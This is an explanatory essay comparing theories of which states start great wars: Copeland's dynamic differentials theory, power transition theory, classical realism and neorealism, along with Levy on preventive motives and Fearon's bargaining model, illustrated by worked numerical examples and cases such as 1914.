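# Do declining powers start great wars? Dynamic differentials theory, preventive war and the race for advanced AI

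## Which states start great wars, according to the rival theories?

Dynamic differentials theory seeks to explain the largest wars, those that draw in most of the strong states of their day. Dale Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, argued that the state most likely to begin such a war is the one with the strongest armed forces, once its leaders expect to lose that lead. In power transition theory, which the American political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, a rising state instead attacks because it is unhappy with an international order that others built. Jack Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, was more cautious than Copeland later would be. He argued that fear of decline gives leaders a motive for war, but that this motive is one contributory cause among others.

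A rising state and a declining one can each have a reason to start a war. Suppose that state A holds 60 percent of two rivals' combined military power, state B holds 40 percent, and everyone expects the shares to swap within ten years. A has its best chance of winning now, while B's will come in ten years, so if only relative power mattered, A should attack first. But B has more reason to want change, because the borders, trade rules and ranking of states were settled when it was weak, and its power to change them grows every year.

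Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC), gave an explanation that both camps can quote: Athens grew, Sparta took alarm, and war became inevitable. Historians still disagree about who started it, according to Robert Gilpin's *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988). Most treat an Athenian decree against the city of Megara as the trigger, but one can just as easily call the decree the first act of a war that Sparta and its allies had already begun. Modern tallies don't settle the question either. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. That count shows how often such pairs fight, but it doesn't establish which side tends to move first.

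### Great powers, major war and polarity

A great power is one of the strongest states of its time. Scholars disagree on where to draw the line, but one common test is whether a state could preserve its independence against any other single state. Another popular test, whether a state could fight a major war, is circular because a major war is by definition a war among great powers. In a major war, all or most of the great powers fight at full intensity, and some may not survive as great powers.

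Gilpin prefers the term "hegemonic war" and adds the condition that the war must decide who leads the international system and on what terms. He counts the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War as hegemonic wars. His definition also assumes a contest between a dominant state and a challenger, which Copeland's does not.

In all these theories, power is relative. As Levy points out, a state whose army and economy grow every year is still in decline if its rival's grow faster. This decline can be quick. If a state is twice as strong as its rival and grows at 2 percent a year while the rival grows at 5 percent, the two will be equally strong in about 24 years.

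A system with two great powers is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Europe was multipolar in 1914, while the United States and the Soviet Union formed a bipolar system during the Cold War. Copeland also counts three earlier pairs as bipolar: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs.

### Four answers

Classical realists, most prominently Hans Morgenthau, expect the strongest state to start great wars. If it is much stronger than the rest, its leaders can hope to win with bearable losses, whereas an attacker facing states of roughly equal power risks heavy losses and is less likely to win. On this reasoning, a multipolar system is safer than a bipolar one because several weaker states can band together against a strong state, while a bipolar system has no third power to recruit. Morgenthau traced conflict both to competition for scarce goods and to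 a desire for power for its own sake. Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, reads him as leaning toward the second.

Copeland has two awkward sets of facts for the classical realists. In 1914 two tight alliances of about equal strength faced each other, and war came anyway. And in his three early bipolar cases war broke out when the two great powers were essentially equal, which is just when the balance should have deterred both. He traces the trouble to the theory's reliance on snapshots. Classical realists compare how strong states are at a given moment and pay much less attention to where each is heading. (Morgenthau did recognize preventive war as a problem, but he never worked out when to expect it.)

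Waltz's theory, neorealism, starts from anarchy rather than a lust for power. Anarchy here means only that no authority above the states holds a monopoly of legitimate force, so each state has to look after its own safety. The weapons it buys make its neighbours less safe, so they buy weapons too, which confirms the first state's worry. States that want only security can therefore end up at war. The variable in Waltz's theory is the number of great powers and, unlike the classical realists, he considers multipolar systems the dangerous ones.

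Waltz's main example is again 1914. If Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow, because without Austria-Hungary it would have stood alone in the middle of Europe. Russia was tied to France in the same way. Each ally could drag the others into war but could not restrain them. Waltz contrasts this with 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. The United States disowned the attack and put heavy financial pressure on one of the two, which it could do because its own safety did not depend on theirs. Leaders in a multipolar system also misjudge who will oppose them. Leaders in a bipolar system are more prone to overreact, but Waltz thinks this is the lesser evil because at worst it leads to spending on unnecessary arms and perhaps some limited wars.

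Waltz's neorealism does not predict which state will start a war, and he acknowledges this. He built it to explain why war recurs and how its frequency varies with the number of great powers. He says the causes of any given war lie in the people and situations involved. Copeland finds this too modest. If polarity is the only structural variable, structure cannot explain why war broke out in 1914 and not in 1904, because Europe was equally multipolar in both years.

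Organski put movement at the centre. His chain of causes runs roughly like this:

1. One state sits at the top of a hierarchy and maintains an international order that suits it. (This is what "dominant state" means for Organski. For Copeland the term means the state with the greatest military power, and the two need not coincide.)
2. States grow at uneven rates. Organski laid most of the stress on industrialization, which reaches countries at different times, so that a large latecomer can gain quickly on an early starter.
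3. The latecomer draws close to the dominant state in power.
4. If its leaders are dissatisfied, meaning that they think the order denies them the status and rewards their strength now deserves, they would sooner rewrite the order than live under it.
5. Near equality they have a real chance of winning for the first time, and they attack.

Organski therefore sees danger in the equality that reassured the classical realists. A summary on the website E-International Relations puts the highest risk at the point where the dissatisfied riser has reached parity with the dominant state or even overtaken it. The timing is a real difficulty for the theory. Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it drew level. But when he and Jacek Kugler checked the record in *The War Ledger* (1980), they found, in a passage Copeland quotes, that the two world wars came after Germany had passed Britain,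 though before Germany's coalition had passed Britain's.

Power transition theory also relies heavily on the rising state's dissatisfaction. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war, which power transition theorists can explain by saying that the Americans were content with the existing order. But the case is no easier for theories that expect the declining state to strike, and Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, cites Britain as a declining state that held back. Both sides need some further condition to explain why there was no war.

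Much of Gilpin's account resembles Organski's, and surveys of the field usually discuss the two together. Gilpin's argument in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) is economic. The dominant state spends more and more to defend its position while its technology and methods spread to others. Meanwhile, the rising state finds it easier to change the system, so it seeks more change. Territory, rules and prestige still reflect the old distribution of power. Gilpin calls this mismatch disequilibrium, and he thinks war has been the main way of ending it.

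Gilpin also considers what the dominant state can do about its position, and this part of his book is hard to reconcile with Organski. The state can find more resources through taxes, tribute or innovation. It can cut its commitments, as Britain did to concentrate on Germany when it gave way to the United States in the Caribbean, allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Or it can destroy the challenger while still holding the military advantage. Gilpin calls preventive war the "first and most attractive response" to decline and says that statesmen who saw a choice between declining and fighting have mostly fought, though he warns that they soon lose control of what they start.

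Copeland groups Gilpin with Organski, among those who expect the rising state to attack. That seems a little unfair. Gilpin wrote in his 1988 article that the theory does not necessarily address which side is responsible, and that it is often impossible to establish who began a given war. His account is better read as explaining when a system is ripe for a great war, while leaving open who attacks.

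The last of the four answers is that the declining state attacks, and it rests on the idea of preventive war. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because its leaders expect it to be weaker relative to a rival later. People often confuse it with a preemptive attack, a first strike against an enemy that the state believes is about to attack. Levy classes Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt's airfields as preemptive because an attack seemed imminent, and its 1981 bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor as preventive because the danger lay in a nuclear capability that Iraq did not yet have.

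Preemption and preventive war differ in what leaders want. Leaders who preempt would usually prefer no war and think they have no choice, while those who act preventively want war now because they fear a worse one later. The distinction does not depend on scale, since both a single air raid and an all-out war can be preventive. Nor does it matter much who fires first, because a government bent on preventive war may try to provoke its rival into the opening move so as to look like the victim. Levy is wary of the label "preventive war" because he can think of no war for which fear of a worse one later was sufficient by itself. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive and ask how much it contributed.

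Sparta is the oldest example. In Gilpin's account, the Spartans came to believe that time was on Athens's side, and from then on they had only to decide when to fight. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then, but Gilpin thinks this hardly matters because the Spartans acted on what they believed.

Copeland made this logic into a general theory of major war. He assumes that states want security and cannot be sure what others will want in future, so he does not need Morgenthau's lust for power or Organski's dissatisfaction to explain war. He keeps the classical realists' idea that the attacker is militarily strong, and Organski and Gilpin's idea that trends in power matter. But he objects to Organski that a state that is still rising has reason to wait, because it could win more easily later.

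Organski treats Germany in 1914 as the challenger and Britain as the dominant state. Copeland treats Germany as the dominant state because it had the strongest military in Europe, and he sees Russia as the rival that concerned its leaders. Organski and Copeland disagree mainly about Germany's motive for war and hardly at all about its strength, since Organski and Kugler also concluded that it had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913. Organski thinks German leaders went to war because they were dissatisfied with their place in the existing order, while Copeland thinks they did so because they expected their own strength to decline soon.

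## What does dynamic differentials theory claim?

Copeland derives his view of Germany from general assumptions about states. He assumes that they want security, are unsure of one another's future aims, and are rational, meaning that their leaders weigh the likely results of each option before choosing. Much of the theory depends on the uncertainty. A rival's leaders may sincerely want peace today, but nobody can be sure what its leaders will want in twenty years, when the country may be far stronger. So a state can have reason to fear a neighbour that has never threatened it.

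Copeland holds ideology, domestic politics and the character of leaders constant, although they differ from state to state. The variable in his theory is the dynamic differential, which is the gap in military power between great powers and the expected trend in that gap. Wei Zongyou's 2002 review, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another Realist Reading of the Origins of Major War"), likens the method to microeconomics. An economist can assume that every firm wants profit and then predict how firms respond to a change in prices, without asking what their managers are like. Copeland thinks that such a theory can explain when a particular state will turn to war, which Waltz's theory could not.

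Neither the gap in power nor the trend is enough on its own. A strong state that is still gaining has no reason to hurry, and a weak state in decline may badly want a war but would probably lose. Copeland expects the attack to come from a state that is both strong and declining, because only such a state has both the motive and the means. According to Wei's summary, Copeland goes further and argues that if states are rational and seek only security, every major war must be a preventive war.

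Copeland adds that in a system with three or more great powers, the declining state is likely to attack only if it has a marked military lead. In a system with two, it may attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes when it is weaker. He also argues that major war becomes more likely when leaders expect the decline to be deep and see no way to stop it.

The theory covers very few wars. Copeland tests it on thirteen cases from ten periods between ancient Greece and the 1960s, including some crises that stopped short of war. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Vietnam War killed many people but do not qualify as major wars because they stayed bilateral or regional.

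### Why the number of great powers matters

Suppose that four great powers have military strengths of 100, 60, 50 and 40, and that the strongest expects to decline. Its rivals have a combined strength of 150, so it can't count on beating them all at once. But it could comfortably beat any one of them, and it is roughly a match for any two (the pairs add up to 110, 100 and 90). If it moves quickly, or if some rivals hold back hoping others will fight, it has a real chance of winning, so Copeland would expect a risk of major war.

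If the strengths were instead 100, 95, 90 and 85, and the leader were declining just as fast, its rivals would have 270 between them. Even if they never formed a coalition, a war against one of them would be nearly even. If the leader fought the state with 95 to keep first place, and won but lost 40 units of its own strength, it would end up third with 60, behind the two bystanders with 90 and 85. It would do better to accept the decline or find an ally.

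Finally, without the two weakest states, only those with 100 and 95 remain. The odds in a war between them are the same as before, but the leader no longer has to worry about a coalition or about bystanders who gain from its losses. It also has no strong ally to turn to as its rival grows. If it expects the balance to be 80 against 110 in ten years, a nearly even fight today may be the best chance it will get. The same reasoning can apply to the state with 95. If it is the one in decline, its odds are better now, at 95 against 100, than they will be later, at 75 against 100.

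The table compares what the four theories imply for these systems. For power transition theory, it treats the numbers as overall national power.

| Strengths (leader declining) | Dynamic differentials | Classical realism | Neorealism | Power transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 50, 40 | Dangerous | Dangerous unless the weaker three ally | Dangerous, since there are several great powers | Safe while the leader stays far ahead |
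| 100, 95, 90, 85 | Fairly safe | Safe | Dangerous, for the same reason | Dangerous if the second state is dissatisfied |
| 100, 95 | Dangerous | Fairly safe while the two stay level | Safer | Dangerous if the second state is dissatisfied |

The last two rows best distinguish the theories. Classical realists consider both balances reassuring, while Organski considers both dangerous. Copeland and Waltz each think one is much more dangerous than the other, but disagree about which.

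Copeland's condition for multipolar systems is less precise than it looks in the example. He requires "significant" superiority, and a leader at 100 with rivals at 80, 70 and 60 would be hard to classify. This leaves some room to decide, after a state has attacked, that its lead must have been large enough.

### Military, economic and potential power

Copeland divides power into three kinds. Military power is what a state can fight with now. Economic power is the total output of its economy. Potential power is everything a state could eventually turn into output, including its population, raw materials, level of technology and education, and undeveloped land.

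In his theory, a state that leads in military power but trails in the other two has the most to fear. Imagine that state A has 50 million people and state B has 150 million. A is richer per head, so its economy is slightly larger, at 100 units against B's 90. A spends 6 percent of its output on its armed forces and B spends 4 percent, which gives military budgets of 6 and 3.6. B's people are still poor. If their output per head doubles while A's economy stands still, B's economy grows to 180 and its military budget to 7.2. B then outspends A without devoting a larger share of its output to arms. A can raise its share to keep up, but B has far more room to do the same.

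A also has few peaceful remedies. It can reform its economy, but reform won't add another 100 million people. Conquest is one of the few quick ways to gain land, people and resources on that scale, which helps explain why such a state might go to war rather than rely on reform alone.

This is one of three kinds of decline that Wei lists from the book. Another is stagnation, in which a state's economy, technology and social foundations keep falling behind those of other states. Copeland regards both as deep and close to irreversible, and expects a dominant state suffering from either to consider preventive war. He calls the third a "power oscillation", in which a rival has had some short-term success, perhaps in an arms race or in winning over an ally, and the declining state could recover the lost ground if it acted. Copeland expects such a state to take a hard line or even provoke a crisis,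 but not normally to start a war.

### Choices short of war

Leaders who fear decline can also make concessions, build up their forces, try to contain the rival, or start a crisis to force it to back down. Copeland's second chapter explains how they choose. If a hard line can slow or reverse the decline, a rational leader will prefer it to major war. But the rival may respond in kind, each side may read the other's precautions as preparations for attack, and the two may end up in a major war that neither intended. Leaders therefore have to weigh the risk of an accidental war against the risk of being weak later.

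Leaders in this model try to maximize their state's expected probability of survival, according to Henripin (2007) in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, a McGill University master's thesis that reviews the main theories of major war. That probability depends on how likely the rising state is to attack later and how likely the declining state is to survive that attack.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose a dominant state would have a 70 percent chance of surviving a major war if it fought today.

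- **The decline is moderate and reversible.** If the state does nothing, there is a 30 percent chance that its rival attacks later, and it would then have a 40 percent chance of survival. Its overall chance of survival is 82 percent. A hard line brings a 10 percent risk of war now, but it otherwise cuts the chance of a later attack to 10 percent and raises the chance of surviving one to 60 percent. That comes to 93 percent. The hard line is the best choice, and war, at 70 percent, is the worst.
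- **The decline is deep and nearly inevitable.** If the state does nothing, there is a 60 percent chance of a later attack and a 30 percent chance of surviving it, for an overall chance of 58 percent. A hard line carries the same 10 percent risk of war now and hardly helps, cutting the chance of a later attack only to 55 percent. That comes to 62 percent. War today, still at 70 percent, is now the best choice.

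The dominant state is equally strong today in both cases, and its rival need not be any more hostile. The cases differ in how far the state expects to fall and whether anything short of war would help. The best choice also depends on the risk of a spiral. In the moderate case, the hard line is better than doing nothing only if the risk of an accidental war is below about 54 percent.

Copeland uses the model to explain crises as well as wars. He argues that in each of the key crises of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous phase. The model also lets him answer the obvious objection that many states decline without attacking anyone. But it makes the theory harder to test. A declining state may concede, arm, threaten or attack, depending on its leaders' estimates of several risks, so its behaviour can count for or against the theory only if there is good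 evidence of those estimates.

Henripin's main criticism is that Copeland turns a reasonable assumption into an extreme one. Realists usually assume that states want at least to survive, but Copeland assumes that leaders want only to maximize their chance of survival. Henripin says such leaders would do anything, including start a preventive war, to avert even a tiny risk of destruction. This is a slight overstatement, because a preventive war can also destroy the state that starts it. In the moderate case above, leaders who cared only about survival would still reject war.

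But his criticism is strong in the case of deep decline. Suppose that leaders also care about the damage a major war would do to their country, and value survival after such a war at 0.6, survival in peace at 1 and destruction at 0. If the chances of war and survival stay the same as before, the hard line scores 0.54, doing nothing scores 0.51, and war today, which was previously the best choice, scores 0.42. The best choice therefore depends on whether leaders care only about survival or also about the damage, and Copeland assumes the answer.

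Henripin also doubts that a rival's intentions are as unknowable as Copeland supposes. He repeats the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's criticism of earlier arguments of this sort, that they confuse the means to attack with the wish to do so. He also cites Andrew Kydd, who argues that a rising state can signal its preferences credibly, for instance by accepting limits on its forces that a state planning conquest would refuse. Copeland's best defence is that he is concerned with future intentions. Rivals can learn something about today's government from such a signal, but it may not bind a later government that inherits the extra power.

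### Would a rising state wait?

Copeland objects to Organski that a rising challenger gains by waiting, because each further year of growth improves its odds of winning and reduces the losses it would suffer in doing so. It may also get much of what it wants without a fight. The objection holds even if the challenger wants status rather than security, since a quick victory with few losses brings more status too. Henripin, who is otherwise critical of Copeland, finds this objection compelling. He thinks attacking early could be rational only if leaders ignored the future altogether.

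Simple arithmetic suggests that they wouldn't have to be quite that short-sighted. Suppose that a challenger has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1 if it fights today, with expected war losses of 0.2. In ten years it would have an 80 percent chance, with losses of 0.1. The expected gain is 0.3 today and 0.7 later, so a patient government waits. A government that discounts the future by more than about 9 percent a year would rather fight today. That rate is steep but not absurd, since a ruler who sees a one-in-ten chance each year of losing office, and who cares only about gains made while in power, would discount the future at least that much. Copeland's objection is strong against a challenger whose leaders think about the state's long-term interests, but weaker against an ageing dictator or a government that fears the next election.

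A defender of Organski might also argue that the challenger attacks first because it expects the leading state to attack. This could well happen, but the defender would be conceding most of Copeland's argument, since the danger would then come from the declining state's motive for war.

Later power transition theorists have moved the expected attack to parity or slightly after, but this doesn't help their theory much either. If the challenger has overtaken the leader and is still growing, it still has reason to wait. If its growth is about to end, it has reason to fight now, but it is then a very strong state that expects to decline, and Copeland would also expect it to attack.

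DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged that the research programme as a whole had generally made progress, but they found signs of degeneration in how it treated the timing of wars, who starts them, and the causal mechanisms. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought that a research programme degenerates when its defenders keep patching it to fit awkward facts without predicting anything new. Henripin found the same gap in formal models from the power transition tradition. Some of these models begin only after the shift in power is over, and others leave out the possibility that the dominant state might attack.

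Douglas Lemke, a power transition theorist, found in a 2003 statistical reply that the preventive motive was not strongly correlated with war. Henripin is not persuaded, because Lemke's data covered 68,853 "dyad-years" (one pair of states in one year). Most of these pairs do not consist of a leading state and its challenger, so a weak average result might hide a strong effect among the few that do.

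Lemke's other point is harder to answer. If declining states attack to prevent their rivals from catching up, wars should come long before parity, when the dominant state could win most easily. *Power transition in process* (Duan 2025) suggests that a dominant state may wait because it has trouble identifying which country will become its challenger, and because a rising state may deliberately accommodate it to avoid early hostility. The second reason fits well with Copeland's view that rising states have every reason to avoid confrontation. Copeland can also reply that leaders try less dangerous remedies first, or that they don't yet regard the decline as inevitable. These answers are sensible, but they make it harder to predict when the attack should come.

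### Which state was dominant in 1914?

Organski and Copeland disagree partly over what "dominant" means. Organski calls Britain the dominant state of 1914 because its navy, empire and role in world trade and finance put it at the head of the international order, while Copeland calls Germany dominant because of its military strength.

Copeland draws much of his support on this point from two scholars in the other camp, Kugler and William Domke, who compared the military power that each side actually mobilized. They found that Germany in 1914 was almost as strong as Britain, Russia and France combined. By their figures, it was almost twice as strong as Britain and France together in 1939–40, and in 1941–42 it matched the Soviet Union on the eastern front while still fighting in the west. Copeland argues that a Germany only as strong as Britain could not have fought several great powers at once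 and come so close to winning.

Some power transition theorists responded by comparing alliances instead of single states. Woosang Kim, in a statistical reworking of Organski's argument, found that major wars occur near equality only if one adds in the strength of each side's allies. Copeland thinks this gives up the theory's main challenge to classical realism, since both camps now accept that Germany was much stronger than any other single state and that it faced a coalition of about equal strength. It also makes the theory harder to apply in advance, because leaders often don't know which allies will turn up. (Britain's entry into the war in 1914 is the usual example.)

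Whether Germany was rising or declining depends on which rival it is compared with. Germany had been rising relative to Britain for decades and had already overtaken it, but Copeland argues that German leaders expected to decline relative to Russia. A follower of Organski can therefore say that a rising challenger started the war, while Copeland can say that a declining dominant state did, and both can be describing the same decision by the same government. Henripin shows how easily the two accounts mix. He accepts Copeland's point that a rising state should wait, and his own model allows the challenger to attack once its rise is over. Yet he concludes that the First World War was basically a German challenge to the British-led order.

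Even with better definitions, Copeland and Organski would still disagree about what motivated German leaders. If Copeland is right, those leaders worried mostly about Russia's future strength, and a larger share of colonies or prestige would not have reassured them. Organski's theory implies that they cared mostly about Germany's place in the existing order and would have remained dissatisfied even if Russia had recovered more slowly. Documents from the time can provide evidence about which concern mattered more.

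The definitions also matter less when one state leads both the international order and the military ranking, as the United States did when Copeland's book came out. Organski and Copeland then agree on which state is dominant but disagree about which one to worry about. Organski had reason to fear an attack by a rising and dissatisfied China. Copeland expected China to stay peaceful while it rose, and thought the United States' reaction mattered more.

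According to Wei, Copeland argued in 2000 that the United States could safely keep trading and talking with China for the time being, because it was still far ahead in military, economic and potential power. But he noted that China's economy had been growing two or three times as fast as any other great power's since the 1980s, and that its total output might catch up with America's within a few decades. He expected a harder choice in ten or twenty years. Whether the United States then turned to containment would depend less on China's goodwill than on how deep and inevitable Americans thought their decline was, and on how risky they judged a hard line to be.

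### Reviews and later work

Reviewers mostly admired the theory and had more doubts about the history. William Reed (2001), in a review also titled *The Origins of Major War*, called Copeland's diagnosis and prescriptions "substantially correct", though he found only "some evidence" in the book for the link between power differentials and major war. Wei praised the reasoning and the use of archives but suspected that some readers would not accept that Germany fought both world wars mainly because it feared Russia's growth. Henripin notes that two other reviewers, Kaufman and Taliaferro, considered Copeland's readings of history controversial. Levy's endorsement on the publisher's page for the book described some of the interpretations as "provocative", which he plainly meant as praise.

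These doubts matter more for Copeland than they might for a theorist with hundreds of cases, because he has only a handful of major wars to work with. The two world wars are the best documented of these, and if the standard view of either is right instead of his, he loses a good part of his evidence.

Henripin also asks how a state becomes dominant in the first place. If states fear for their survival and cannot trust each other's intentions, they should gang up on any state that is about to become much stronger than the rest. Copeland can answer that coalitions are hard to organize because each member would like the others to make the sacrifices. Henripin accepts that this may be right, but he would still expect history to contain more wars in which several states join forces to stop a future dominant power.

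Copeland's later books are about trade. *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) takes up an old argument between liberals and realists. According to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in *International Security*, liberals hold that trade promotes peace because states would lose that trade in a war. Realists reply that a state that depends on foreign goods is vulnerable, and may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. The essay finds considerable evidence for both views. Copeland argues that the effect of dependence varies with what leaders expect. It gives them a reason to keep the peace if they think trade will continue, and a reason to fight if they fear that others will cut them off.

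According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, a favourable account of Copeland's later work, he argues, for example, that Japan tried hard to make peace with the United States until 1941, when an American embargo pushed its leaders into a desperate war for the country's survival. He finds that economic interdependence played a moderate or strong causal role in thirty of the forty periods he studied. He judged each case himself, so the figure shows how widely he thinks the argument applies but is not an independent test of it.

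The trade argument adds a cause of decline to the older theory, since a state that loses access to oil or markets will grow weaker even if nothing is wrong at home. It also means that a rival can cause or stop such a decline by changing its own policy. But Japan in 1941 was far weaker than the United States, in a world with several great powers. Under the conditions Copeland set out in 2000, a state in that position should not have been the one to attack. He could answer that Japan was joining a major war that Germany had already begun. Still, the case suggests that fear of decline can drive a state to attack even when it has no military lead.

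Copeland now calls his approach "dynamic realism" and presents it as a compromise between two schools. Offensive realists think a state may need to expand to guard against future threats, while defensive realists warn that expansion can create those threats. Copeland thinks both dangers are real and leaders have to balance them, much as they do in the second chapter of his first book. He also says they must keep judging how likely it is that a rival is "nasty rather than nice". This seems to partly answer Henripin's complaint, because leaders who can make that judgement have some idea of their rival's intentions.

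Domestic politics still plays only a small part in the theory. Copeland accepts that ideology sparked the wars of the French Revolution and that nationalism drove the wars of German and Italian unification, but treats these cases as exceptions. He also suggests that democracies are less likely to fight each other only when both are economically developed, because developed countries can more easily build strong trade ties. *Responsible Statecraft* objects that he overlooks an explanation from Levy and William Thompson's book *The Arc of War*. In their account, developed states make war more costly and trade more rewarding for other countries, so two developed states have good reason to avoid war with each other whether or not they are democracies.

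In *A World Safe for Commerce*, his history of American foreign policy, Copeland applies the trade argument to China. He warns that an all-out effort to contain China's economy could push it into a conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea. He advises the United States to keep strong forces in East Asia while assuring China that trade will continue as long as it avoids aggression. This advice is hard to reconcile with his first book, because trade that reassures China may also help it grow faster than the United States, causing the decline that he expects a dominant state to fear.

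## When does fear of decline lead to war instead of a bargain?

Many declining states never attack the rival they fear. Copeland argues that whether they attack depends on their military rank, the number of great powers and the depth of their decline. In 1987, Levy had asked more narrowly what makes fear of decline a stronger or weaker motive for war, whichever state feels it. But his answer doesn't explain why states would fight rather than bargain. War harms both sides, so a declining state and its rival should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

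### What makes the motive stronger

Levy argues that whether fear of decline leads to war depends on what leaders expect: how fast their military position will worsen, how far behind they will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely they are to win a war now with acceptable losses.

Speed matters partly because a fast decline leaves a state less time to try alternatives to war. A state with twenty years can rearm, look for allies or come to terms with its rival, while a state with three years may manage none of these. In his 2011 restatement, Levy adds that leaders rarely know how far a rival will rise, so they treat the speed of its rise as a clue. He also thinks they are more likely to fight over a shift in power that they expect to last than over one they expect to be temporary.

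The larger the expected gap, the worse the declining state's odds in a later war and the more it would have to concede to avoid one. A full reversal of rank is therefore more dangerous than a partial one. But a small shift can also cause alarm if it carries the rival across a threshold. Levy's clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Another is the Trans-Siberian railway, which worried Japan in 1904 because it would let Russia deploy much more force in East Asia.

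Leaders who think a later war is unlikely have less reason to fight now, even if they expect a steep decline. Levy thinks the preventive motive was important when Frederick the Great of Prussia opened the Seven Years' War in Europe in 1756, largely because Frederick considered war inevitable. By "inevitable", Levy notes, statesmen presumably mean very likely. Israel's leaders also expected a "second round" with Egypt after Czechoslovakia agreed to sell Egypt arms in 1955. Leaders don't need to be as sure that war is coming to launch a limited strike, because it puts less at risk.

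Weak states rarely act on the motive for preventive war because they are unlikely to win now. But a very large advantage makes war less urgent. If a state is ten times as strong as its rival, the rival's growth is no immediate threat, and leaders can wait. The motive should therefore be strongest in states that can still win but foresee losing their advantage. This partly answers Lemke's question about why declining states don't attack long before parity.

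However, while leaders wait and learn more each year about how fast and how far the rival will rise, their chance of winning a war falls. By the time they are sure that the decline is serious, they may no longer be able to do anything about it.

Alliances and economic reform could in principle remove the need for war. Levy's working hypothesis is that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for their long-term security, because alliances shift with domestic politics. An alliance also does not slow the rival's growth. Reform deals with the decline more directly but takes a long time, so it suits a state that faces no immediate danger.

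### Risk, soldiers and domestic politics

Levy uses experimental psychology to explain one reason leaders with the same expectations can choose differently. People usually take a sure gain over a gamble that would bring them 20 or 30 percent more on average, but they usually gamble to avoid a sure loss, even if the gamble is worse on average. Leaders who regard decline as a sure loss may therefore choose war at odds they would otherwise refuse. The same finding counts against Organski, since a rising state that can expect a nearly certain gain should be reluctant to risk it in a war.

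Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, thought politicians would rarely risk everything now for a speculative gain in the distant future. Levy replies that doing nothing is also a gamble, and cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains. It is uncertain how well findings about individuals and lotteries apply to governments. Levy himself says leaders' attitudes to risk are hard to measure even in a single case.

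The same military forecast may also be more likely to lead to war where generals have more say in the decision. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian and later the German general staff, favoured preventive action against France in 1867 and against Russia in 1887. Bismarck, the chancellor, blocked such demands several times and compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". The army gained political influence after he left office in 1890.

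Domestic trouble can add to the preventive motive by weakening the army, and it may also make leaders hope that a war would restore their popularity. Economic decline often does both, so Levy expects the preventive motive and the search for a foreign scapegoat to appear together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a war. He also considers it plausible that democracies are slower to act on the preventive motive, because elected leaders must answer for a war they start today but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. He rejects the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars.

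### Levy's motive and Copeland's theory

Levy avoids the label "preventive war" partly because it assumes what caused the war. Even if a war would not have happened without fear of decline, as Levy says of Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, other causes may have been just as necessary. He therefore treats this fear as a link between a shift in power and war. Leaders notice the shift and become afraid, and their fear makes war more likely to some degree.

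Levy thinks this motive for war is more common in the leading state of a system or region, but he allows that any state may feel it if it is declining against a particular rival. He suggests Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as a possible example. Two enemies can also feel it at the same time. Before their war of 1870, France feared Prussia's rise while Prussia worried about French army reforms. This can happen if one side misreads the trend, or if the two sides are looking at different kinds of power.

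Copeland makes a bolder claim, but about fewer wars. Levy's account covers everything from an air raid to a world war and allows for the influence of generals, voters and attitudes to risk, so it fits more cases. But it is harder to refute, because Levy gives no rule for weighing the four expectations against one another. Levy acknowledged the difference in 2011, when he described most of the literature as a set of separate hypotheses and credited Copeland with a more integrated theory.

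### Why don't the two states make a deal?

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.1 to the weaker, so any split that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off than war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal.

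One reason fear of decline can lead to war instead of a bargain is that leaders hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and a sound plan, but they could not prove this to the Russians without revealing the plan.

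The other reason is the commitment problem: both sides can see a good deal, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. No authority above the states can enforce their promises, and a state that becomes much stronger next year will have the means and the incentive to demand new terms.

Some disputes also seem impossible to settle because nobody can divide the thing at stake, such as a holy place. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this is a commitment problem too. Two states could avoid fighting by drawing lots for the holy place, with the odds matched to their chances in a war, but the loser would probably refuse to hand it over.

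In a simple version of Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state proposes a split, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses 0.1 once from the fighting. The declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 40 percent chance in the second. Both sides know all of this.

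If the declining state fights tomorrow, it can expect 0.4 minus 0.1, or 0.3, so the rising state will offer it 0.3 and keep 0.7. If it fights today, it fights for both prizes and can expect 0.8 times 2, minus 0.1, or 1.5. The most its rival can offer today is all of today's prize, which is worth 1. With the 0.3 it will get tomorrow, peace is worth at most 1.3, so the declining state fights today.

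If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 70 percent, the rising state will have to leave it 0.6 tomorrow. Peace is then worth up to 1.6 to the declining state, so the two can avoid war. The rising state has to concede at least 0.9 today, but it can still keep as much as 0.5 over the two periods, compared with 0.3 from a war.

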